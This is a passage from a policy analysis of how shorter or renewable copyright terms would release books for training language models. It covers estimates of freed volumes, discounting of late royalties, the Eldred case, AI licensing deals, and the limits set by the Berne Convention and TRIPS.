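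HathiTrust's collection also gives a rough upper limit on how much text a change in the term for books could release. If its roughly 10.6 million closed volumes all came out of copyright, they would add at most about 2.6 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of what recent large models train on. Google has more than twice as many scans, and newspapers would add a good deal more. But no change in the term for books would by itself release as much text as the web provides.

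### Earlier estimates

David and Rubin (2008), in *Restricting Access to Books on the Internet*, calculated how many books would have entered the American public domain if Congress had never changed the 1909 rule. For each year *i*, their formula is

books freed in year *i* = R(*i* − 28) − N(*i*) + N(*i* − 28)

where R is the number of books registered in a year and N the number renewed. The first two terms count books that reach 28 years without a renewal, and the last counts books whose renewal term has run out.

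They found that by 2027 the changes since 1962 would have kept more than 3.5 million books out of the public domain. That is about three times the estimate above, mainly because they counted copyright registrations, which include pamphlets and, from 1984, computer-readable texts. They also used renewal rates of 3% to 20%, which are lower than those for books alone. The larger number is reasonable for all printed matter, but a pamphlet adds far less text than a book.

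David and Rubin found that the extensions of 1962 and 1998, which lengthened the maximum term, had little effect on the number of books in the public domain. Nearly all the reduction came from the laws of 1976 and 1992, which abolished renewal. But when they assumed that nobody could find out whether a book had been renewed, the extensions had the larger effect, and alone would keep people from freely using 2.3 million books in 2027. A renewal requirement therefore makes many more books free to use only if people can easily search the renewal records.

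For Britain, Pollock's *The Size of the Public Domain (Without Term Extensions)* uses Cambridge University Library's catalogue of 3.46 million items, about 19% of which were in the public domain. A flat 15-year term would have raised that share to 75%. Pollock also gives 52% for the original English rule of 14 years plus a 14-year renewal, but the accompanying count of 1.2 million items is only 35% of the catalogue, so one of those figures must be wrong.

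### What models would learn from the new text

Nobody has trained otherwise identical models on text with cutoffs of 1930, 1950, 1969 and 1997, so the following predictions are inferences from the experiments described earlier.

A 1950 cutoff would add text about the Depression, the Second World War, penicillin and nuclear fission, along with a large body of detective stories and science fiction. A model trained on this text would answer more knowledge questions than talkie, the model with a 1930 cutoff, but its training data would still include almost nothing about computers or DNA. It would learn little new about grammar, which models can already learn well from older text.

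Books from the 1950s and 1960s cover spaceflight, the structure of DNA and the first programming languages. They include much of the literature of the civil rights movement and of newly independent African countries, and early feminist bestsellers such as *The Feminine Mystique* (1963). Post-war cookbooks and repair manuals might also help with everyday reasoning, where the Comma models, trained on openly licensed text, were weakest, although the household technology they describe would be dated.

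Books from 1970 to 1997 would be much more useful for a general-purpose model. They cover personal computers, AIDS and the end of the Cold War in language close to today's, and their scans should contain fewer errors. A developer could combine them with openly licensed code and science to fill the largest gap in existing open corpora, which is modern fiction and non-fiction for general readers. The books freed by the 1909 rule would contain 70 to 250 billion tokens, between a seventh and a half of the size of the cleaned Common Pile. Leading developers would gain less, because they can already buy and scan such books.

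The form of the rule would determine which books from 1970 to 1997 a developer could use. A flat 28-year term would free *Beloved*, but under the 1909 rule its owner would almost certainly have renewed the copyright. The books freed under that rule would mostly be those that had stopped selling, such as superseded textbooks, local histories and forgotten novels. Missing the popular books may limit a model's knowledge less than one would expect, since full text helped most for less popular books in Jia and Nagaraj's test. It could be a more serious loss for learning to write good fiction.

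Prejudice would probably decline more slowly than ignorance. In Madhusudan and colleagues' small test, novels from the 1980s made a model no more likely to describe a woman as chief executive than novels from the 1950s did. A cutoff of 1997 might therefore do little to reduce this stereotype, and some others could get worse. But it would add many more authors who wrote against the prejudices of their time, and a developer could train on their work more often.

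Unlike the other terms, a 14-year term would release two decades of web pages, including the blogs, hobby sites and tutorials that the Common Pile lacks. Archives have copies of only part of the early web, and nobody has a good count of how much usable text survives from before 2012. Book publishers would not have to hand over their clean digital files.

Life-based terms release an author's early and late work at the same time. Moving the EU from life plus 70 to life plus 50 would free Arendt's books of 1951 and 1963 on the same day, along with everything by other authors who died between 1956 and 1975. The work of people who died young becomes free sooner, so soldiers killed in the two world wars are probably overrepresented among the most recent authors whose work is free.

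### Existing works and new ones

A shorter term that applied only to new works would not change how fast open corpora grow until the first of those works entered the public domain. For works published from 2027 onwards, that would happen on 1 January 2056 under a 28-year term and on 1 January 2042 under a 14-year term.

Applying a shorter term to existing works would release text immediately, but it would take rights away from people who already have them, and American owners might demand compensation. Extending the term is easier because most of the people who lose by it don't know that they do.

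Japan and Canada show how an extension works. Both moved from life plus 50 to life plus 70, Japan on 30 December 2018 and Canada on 30 December 2022, in connection with trade agreements. Neither restored copyright in works that were already free, so both public domains simply stopped growing through authors' deaths for twenty years:

| | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Last authors to become free under the old term | Died in 1967 | Died in 1971 |
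| Next authors to become free | Died in 1968, on 1 January 2039 | Died in 1972, on 1 January 2043 |
| Years of deaths withheld so far, as of 2026 | 8 | 4 |

Japan and Canada used to protect works for 50 years after the author's death, but both have extended the term to 70. Under the old term, books by the novelist Yukio Mishima, who died in 1970, would have entered the public domain in Japan in 2021. They will now do so in 2041. Tolkien's would have entered the public domain in Canada in 2024 and will now do so in 2044. In countries that kept the 50-year term, works by people who died in 1975 entered the public domain in 2026. Wikipedia's *2026 in public domain* lists the American composer Leroy Anderson as one of these people.

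Japan's extension of its copyright term has little effect on training, because Japan's exception lets developers train on Mishima's work whether or not it is in copyright. The extension mainly affects people who want to publish his work. Canada had no comparable exception when it extended its term, so its extension affects developers more.

Another extension of copyright terms seems unlikely in the United States. The main trade groups for music and film said they were not seeking one, according to Techdirt's *Copyright Maximalists Throw In The Towel On Term Extension*.

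### Renewal, shorter terms and opting in

The best-developed alternative to a single fixed term is renewable copyright. Landes and Posner (2003), in *Indefinitely Renewable Copyright*, suggested letting owners renew as often as they liked, for a fee each time. They also considered capping the total term, for example at 80 years, with an initial 20 years and up to six ten-year renewals.

Unlimited renewal could enlarge the public domain because few owners would be likely to renew. Owners renewed fewer than 11% of the copyrights of all kinds registered between 1883 and 1964, although renewal cost no more than a few dollars. Of the 10,027 books published in the United States in 1930, only 174 were still in print in 2001. Landes and Posner estimated that the average copyright keeps its value for about 15 years, and that even small increases in the fee discourage renewals. A government could therefore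 enlarge the public domain further by raising the fee. Owners would also have to keep their addresses up to date in a public register, so a corpus builder could find out in seconds whether a book was in the public domain and whom to ask if it wasn't.

They would exclude existing copyrights, because extending those can cost the public a great deal. Under the 20-year version, the first books would therefore become free in the late 2040s. They also suggested that publishers might be allowed to claim copyright in abandoned works, to give them a reason to promote those works. This would work against open corpora by taking texts back out of the public domain.

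The main objection to requiring renewal is that authors forget to renew. Barbara Ringer, who produced the 7% renewal figure, told Congress in 1991 about a "constant procession of tragedies" at the Copyright Office, as authors and widows learned they had missed the deadline. Seven of the nine witnesses supported making renewal automatic. Their concern was fair, but a grace period and an email reminder would prevent most of these losses today, without protecting hundreds of thousands of books whose owners no longer want protection.

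Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who argued *Eldred*, proposed a milder version in 2003. *The Eric Eldred act* (Willison, 2003) describes a fee of $1 to $50, due 50 years into the copyright. Works whose owners did not pay would enter the public domain. If the rule applied now and a quarter of owners paid, it would release about 300,000 American titles from 1964 to 1975. Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced a similar bill with a $1 fee, but Congress did not pass it.

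In 2022 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to bring back a copyright term of 28 years plus a 28-year renewal. The bill, which didn't pass, would have applied to existing works only if the largest entertainment companies owned them, so it would have released some old films and comics but very few books.

Nicklas Lundblad, who used to lead public policy work at Google DeepMind, goes further. Writing for CEPA, a policy institute, he describes copyright that is "radically shortened for all or some categories of works" as low-hanging fruit for Europe, but he doesn't say how short. For most works, any term below life plus 50 years would conflict with the Berne Convention, so this is among the hardest of his proposals to carry out. His more practical proposals are to put publicly funded science and public broadcasters' programmes in the public domain immediately, and to create a simple way for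 owners to donate their works.

Lessig's more recent criticism, in *Zombie Copyright* (2026), is about how copyright begins. He calls the American move to automatic protection in 1976 "an accidental disaster". Congress had commercial publishers in mind when it replaced an opt-in system with one that applies by default. Twenty years later, everybody with a computer was making and copying protected works.

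For training data, ending automatic protection could matter more than any of the shorter terms above. Few people would register a forum post or a product review, so under an opt-in rule most of that text would be in the public domain from the day it appeared. Even if the rule covered only future posts, developers would have new web text within a year instead of waiting for decades. The rule would hurt amateurs who didn't know they had to register, including photographers and illustrators whose pictures a company might then use without paying. Under the Berne Convention, an American law could require registration only for American works.

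### Wider access under the present term

Libraries already hold scans of millions of books, so some organisations want to make better use of them before anyone changes the law. *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to build a shared collection of books for developers who can't afford their own. One uses public domain and openly licensed books, and has the gaps and biases of old text. The other relies on exceptions such as fair use to include books still in copyright.

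Paying for licences wouldn't fill the gap, they argue, because most copyrighted books are no longer on sale and nobody actively manages their rights. Buying e-books wouldn't work either, because their contracts often forbid data mining, and breaking the copy protection can be illegal even when the intended use is lawful. The builder of such a collection would therefore have to scan printed copies. The Open Source Initiative favours this proposal.

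Open Future's *Outline for a European Books Data Commons* (2025) is a detailed plan for the public domain version. Google scanned books for many European libraries under separate contracts. Each library received only its own scans, so only Google can use the whole collection in bulk. The plan would pool the libraries' copies behind a single point of access, using software from Harvard's project. It would need at least four staff and €500,000 to €750,000 a year. Non-commercial users would pay nothing, while companies might have to register, state their purpose and pay. The collection would therefore not be fully open, but a small laboratory could still get far more text than it can now.

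In the United States, Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026) recommends that libraries give academic and non-profit researchers bulk access to books, including those in copyright, through an existing service such as HathiTrust. The plan relies on the fair use rulings for Google Books, HathiTrust and Anthropic. It treats the trial court's decision against ROSS as a warning only for competing commercial products.

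In August 2026, Authors Alliance (2026) announced that the Mellon Foundation had awarded HathiTrust $5 million over five years for a successor project, Transparent Books. According to a newsletter by Cohen, who helped lead the earlier project at Northeastern University, one aim is a financially self-sustaining service for non-commercial research.

| Change | Books it would reach | Who could train on them | Could users republish them? |
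|---|---|---|---|
| 75-year term | Published 1931–1950 | Anyone | Yes |
| 28 + 28 years | Most published 1931–1997 | Anyone | Yes |
| European Books Data Commons | Already in the public domain | Anyone, perhaps for a fee | Depends on the terms of access |
| Public Interest Corpus | Any age, including new books | Academic and non-profit researchers | Presumably not, if in copyright |

A research service could cover books from last year, which none of the shorter terms would release, and libraries could start one without waiting for Congress. But a start-up couldn't use it to build a product, and an outsider couldn't download the books to check a finished model for bias. The European plan would make many old books easier to get but wouldn't add any newer ones. Library access would be more useful than a return to a 75-year term for a researcher studying how models learn from modern books. Someone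 who wants to publish a corpus of twentieth-century writing would need a shorter term, a renewal rule or the owners' permission.

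## What a change of term would mean for creators and treaties

A novelist may spend three years on a book that anyone can copy in minutes. Without copyright, competitors would push the price down to the cost of making a copy, and the novelist might never earn enough to make up for the time spent writing. Copyright therefore encourages people to write. A longer term encourages them further only if the extra years bring in money that they consider when deciding whether to start.

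### What the later years are worth

Money that arrives later is worth less now. At an interest rate of 7%, $1 due in a year is worth 93 cents today, and $1 due in 80 years is worth less than half a cent. Suppose a book's income changes by a fraction g each year and the interest rate is r. The share of a 95-year copyright's value that comes after year n is then

(qⁿ − q⁹⁵) ÷ (1 − q⁹⁵), where q = (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)

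| Income from the book | Interest rate | After year 14 | After year 28 | After year 56 | After year 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7% | 39% | 15% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Constant | 5% | 50% | 25% | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| Falls 5% a year | 7% | 19% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Grows 3% a year | 7% | 58% | 33% | 9.4% | 3.1% |

The last column shows what an author would lose if the term went back from 95 years to 75. Constant income is a generous assumption, since most books stop selling within a few years. Dourado's *Copyright reform and the incentive to create* models the decline with a half-life, the time income takes to halve. If income falls 5% a year, its half-life is about 13.5 years, and the last twenty years of the term are almost worthless.

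A few books keep selling, and an author may hope to write one. If one book in a hundred earned 3% more each year while the others earned 5% less, the last twenty years of copyright would account for 0.1% of the average book's value, ten times the share without that book. If that book also started with fifty times the income of each of the others, the share would be 1.9%. Hits make the late years more valuable, but not by enough to matter much to someone deciding whether to write. By contrast, a 14-year term would cost even the author of a declining book about a fifth of its value.

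### The economists in *Eldred*

Seventeen economists, five of them Nobel laureates, used this kind of calculation to support the challengers in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, the case about the 1998 extension. In *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002) considered an author who writes a book and lives another 30 years. Extending the term from life plus 50 years to life plus 70 raised the copyright's value by 0.33%, and making it perpetual would have added at most another 0.12%.

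Most of the extension's cost came from works that already existed. Readers of those works started paying at once, and at a 7% discount rate, a loss today counts 224 times as much as the same loss in 80 years. The economists also expected fewer new works that build on old ones, such as documentaries, because the people making them would have to find and pay more copyright owners.

The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) did not dispute the arithmetic but held that judging incentives is mainly Congress's task. Congress had heard prominent artists testify that providing for themselves and their heirs encouraged them to create. The head of the Copyright Office had added that income from old works pays for new ones, citing Noah Webster, who lived on income from his spelling book during the twenty years he spent on his dictionary.

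In his dissent, Justice Breyer asked how royalties paid 50 years after a modern Noah Webster's death would help him write anything. He calculated that a 1% chance of earning $100 a year for twenty years, starting 75 years from now, is worth less than seven cents today. Akerlof and colleagues argued that companies don't need extra income from old films to fund new work, because they can borrow for a promising project and the income wouldn't make an unpromising one any better. This argument is weaker for a small press that can't get a bank loan, but few small presses own valuable copyrights that are about to expire.

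### Whether a little more pay brings more works

Liebowitz and Margolis (2004), in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, object that a small rise in pay could still have a large effect, because many people might be just short of the point where writing full-time makes sense. They add that the public would enjoy any additional books immediately but bear the cost of the longer term only decades later.

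They also think average survival rates mislead, because most books never had much value. In a sample of books from the 1920s, 54% of the bestsellers were still in print after 58 years, compared with 33% of the other titles. The sample favours successful books, since a review digest had covered even the other titles, and being in print doesn't show how much a book earned. But the comparison suggests that the few titles that bring in most of the money last longer than the rest.

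The strength of Liebowitz and Margolis's main objection depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when pay rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, the 0.47% rise in pay that the economists calculated for a work made for hire would add about one work for every 200. With an elasticity of 10, it would add about one for every 20. Liebowitz and Margolis show that a high elasticity is possible but present no evidence that it is likely.

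The best historical evidence comes from Italian opera. Napoleon's victories brought French copyright law to some Italian states years before others adopted it, for reasons unrelated to music. Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyrights and Creativity*, found that states with copyright then produced significantly more new operas than those without. The operas were also better, judged by their immediate success and by how long they stayed in performance. Later extensions of the term had little effect. Opera in 1800 was a very different business from publishing today, but the pattern fits the prediction from discounting that copyright encourages new work mainly through its early years of protection.

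### Pollock's estimate of the best term

Rufus Pollock tried to calculate the term at which one more year would do as much harm as good. A longer term encourages new works but keeps prices high on all the works that already exist. In the model of Pollock (2007), in *Forever Minus a Day?*, the best term S satisfies

(1 + r)⁻ˢ × (Σ bᵢ ÷ Σ dᵢbᵢ) = α ÷ (eγ)

Here bᵢ is the fraction of a work's appeal that remains after i years, dᵢ is the value today of $1 due in i years, and e is the elasticity of supply. α is the value readers lose because copyright raises prices, as a share of the value they get, and γ is how much one more new work adds compared with an average one. Pollock used an interest rate of 6%, a 5% yearly loss of appeal, α = 0.12, γ = 0.129 and e = 1. These values give a copyright term of just over 14 years.

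The published version of *Forever Minus a Day?* (Pollock, 2009) gives an optimal copyright term of about 15 years, with a 99% confidence interval extending up to 38. *How Long Should Copyright Last?* (Pollock, 2009), a talk, gives optimal terms from 6.5 to 51.8 years under different assumptions. The longest assumes that works lose only 2% of their appeal each year.

Pollock assumed an elasticity of 1 because he had no measurement to use. With his other values unchanged, an elasticity of 2 gives a best term of about 26 years and an elasticity of 0.5 gives about two, so the estimate of 15 years is sensitive to this assumption. The conclusion that 95 years is too long is much less sensitive, because only an elasticity of more than 100 would justify that term in this model.

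Pollock also assumed that a work's value to the public fades as fast as its sales. That may not hold for training, since a model can still learn facts and vocabulary from an old local history that nobody buys. If it doesn't, the late years of copyright harm the public more than his economic model implies, and the best term would be shorter.

### The case for long terms

Much of the case for long terms doesn't depend on encouraging new work. In 1998 members of Congress repeated the EU's point that people were living longer and added that they were having children later, so life plus 50 no longer reliably covered an author's grandchildren. Discounting does little to weaken this argument, because a royalty with a present value of a fraction of a cent when a novelist was 30 may pay a granddaughter's rent when it arrives. Some authors also care who controls their work after they die, and a long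 term lets the family refuse an adaptation the author would have hated.

Breyer replied that a life-based term already lengthens as people live longer. The money also often goes to companies or distant relatives the author never met. The argument is strongest for life plus 50 and weakens with each generation after that.

Another argument for a longer term is that an owner who expects twenty more years of sales may be more willing to pay to restore a damaged film or prepare a scholarly edition. Akerlof and colleagues reply that owners can often protect such spending in other ways, such as through a trademark or the separate copyright in a new translation. The evidence on old books and recordings described earlier suggests that owners do nothing with most works, though the argument is stronger for films, which are expensive to restore.

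Publishers and studios also value their back catalogues for their steady income. Breyer cited an estimate that only about 2% of copyrights between 55 and 75 years old still earned royalties, but these brought in about $400 million a year. So an extension that is nearly worthless to a new author can be worth billions to the owners of old works that still sell. Whether the public gains depends on what those owners do with the money.

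Liebowitz and Margolis add that a copyright owner can prevent overuse. If every advertiser could use the same song, people might tire of it. This may hold for some music and pictures, but it is hard to see how it applies to training, since training a model on a novel doesn't make readers tire of the book or make it less useful for training other models.

Parity with trading partners is the most practical argument. Congress matched the EU's term and so secured income from Europe, a real gain for the United States, although European readers paid for it. Breyer pointed out that the match was only partial, because the American term of 95 years for older works and works made for hire has no European equivalent.

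### What AI licences change

Copyright owners may now be able to earn money from old books by licensing them for AI training. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins agreed to license selected older non-fiction titles to a technology company for three years if their authors consented. Publishers Weekly's *An AI Licensing Primer for Book Publishers* (2024) reports that the company was believed to be Microsoft. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* says the author and publisher would split the $5,000 fee for each title equally. The Anthropic piracy settlement came to about $3,100 a title, according to Veltman's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026).

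If a developer renewed the HarperCollins licence every three years for the whole term, the fee would average $1,667 a year. Discounted at 7% a year, the payments from years 76 to 95 would be worth about $110 to someone publishing a book today, and half of that would go to the publisher. The same payments would be worth about $17,700 to the owner of a book that is already 75 years old. AI licensing could therefore make present owners much keener to keep the late years of copyright without giving new authors much more reason to write.

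Most old books would probably earn far less than this. Licensing a million of them at $5,000 each would cost a developer $5 billion, and a novel from 1935 also competes with every free novel from 1930. HarperCollins described its deal as a one-off, according to Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024). The article also quotes Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild, who has doubted whether such deals will pay enough to interest authors but thinks $2,500 a book is meaningful for someone with ten titles.

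Rights holders still see a growing market for AI licensing, and Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists agreements as evidence. When money is available, disputes can arise even over books that no longer sell. In September 2026, the Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers to give up their settlement claims on titles long out of print.

If courts let developers train on any book they buy, most of the income from training fees disappears. The late years of the copyright term are worth no more than they were before AI, so owners lose little in training fees if the term is shortened. Some developers might still pay for clean files or for books they can't easily buy.

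### What treaties allow

The Berne Convention's minimum of life plus 50 years rules out most of the shorter terms discussed earlier, at least for foreign works. Leaving the convention would not remove this limit, because TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to follow the same rules. TRIPS also sets a minimum of 50 years from publication for most works whose term doesn't depend on anyone's life, but not for photographs.

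A country that breaks TRIPS can face trade sanctions, though the penalty may be small. The 1998 law that extended American copyrights also let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. A WTO panel found in 2000 that part of this exemption violated TRIPS. The United States paid compensation for three years and kept the exemption. Cutting the copyright term of every foreign book would affect far more owners and provoke a much stronger response.

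Some trade agreements require longer terms than Berne. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada requires life plus 70 years, or 75 years from publication where the term isn't based on the author's life. A flat 75-year term for older American works could satisfy that rule. For foreign works, it would fall below the Berne minimum whenever the author lived more than 25 years after publication. No EU member state can shorten the term by itself, because the directive fixes it for all of them.

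Berne and TRIPS give countries much more freedom over domestic works than foreign ones. Congress could shorten the term for books first published in the United States, or require their owners to register and renew, without changing the rules for foreign books. Most of the estimates in the previous section cover American books, so a reform limited to these could still move much of their text into the public domain.

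Under the rule of the shorter term, such a reform could cost American authors the foreign income that Congress set out to secure in 1998. Publishers could avoid the American rule for future books by publishing them in Britain more than 30 days before the United States, which would make Britain their country of origin.

### Taking back rights already granted

Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. Congress has never shortened existing copyrights, so the courts have not had to decide whether doing so would count as a taking. Owners would argue that it would. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly protects intellectual property.

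At Breyer's figure of $400 million a year, twenty years of royalties would be worth about $4.2 billion at 7% interest. His figure dates from the late 1990s and covers only works of a certain age, so the bill today could be quite different, especially if AI companies were paying for licences. But nearly all the money would go to the owners of a small number of works. A law that released only works whose owners didn't renew would leave the valuable copyrights in place, and most other owners would have little to claim for.

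American law makes it easier to shrink the public domain than to enlarge it. The 1998 extension took nothing out of the public domain, as *Eldred Golan and their Aftermath* (2024) notes. But in *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress may restore copyright in public domain works, as it had done for many foreign ones. Anyone building a public corpus therefore has no constitutional guarantee that a book will stay out of copyright.

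### Reforms that remain possible

Requiring owners to renew copyright in American works is the most promising change to the term itself. It would be safest for works published from 1964 to 1977, whose terms run from publication. In 2013 Maria Pallante, then head of the Copyright Office, suggested a milder version in which some owners would have to register to keep the last twenty years of protection. Applying her version to foreign works could conflict with the Berne Convention's ban on formalities and with the trade agreements that require a term of life plus 70 years.

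Congress could also expand an exception it included in the 1998 law. During the last twenty years of a published work's copyright, a library or archive may copy and distribute it for preservation, scholarship or research. The library or archive must first make a reasonable investigation to confirm that the work is neither in normal commercial use nor available at a reasonable price. In 2026 the exception covers qualifying works from 1931 to 1950. It doesn't cover other people's later use of the copies, and Breyer thought this limit made it nearly useless to anyone building a database.

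A wider version could start earlier in the term and let researchers rely on a library's investigation when they build a corpus. It would not conflict with the Berne minimum term, because the copyright would continue. Treaties allow exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with normal sales or unreasonably harm owners, but a rule for books that nobody is selling has a good chance of meeting that test. An owner who reissued a book could take it out of the scheme, though copies already downloaded would be hard to recall.
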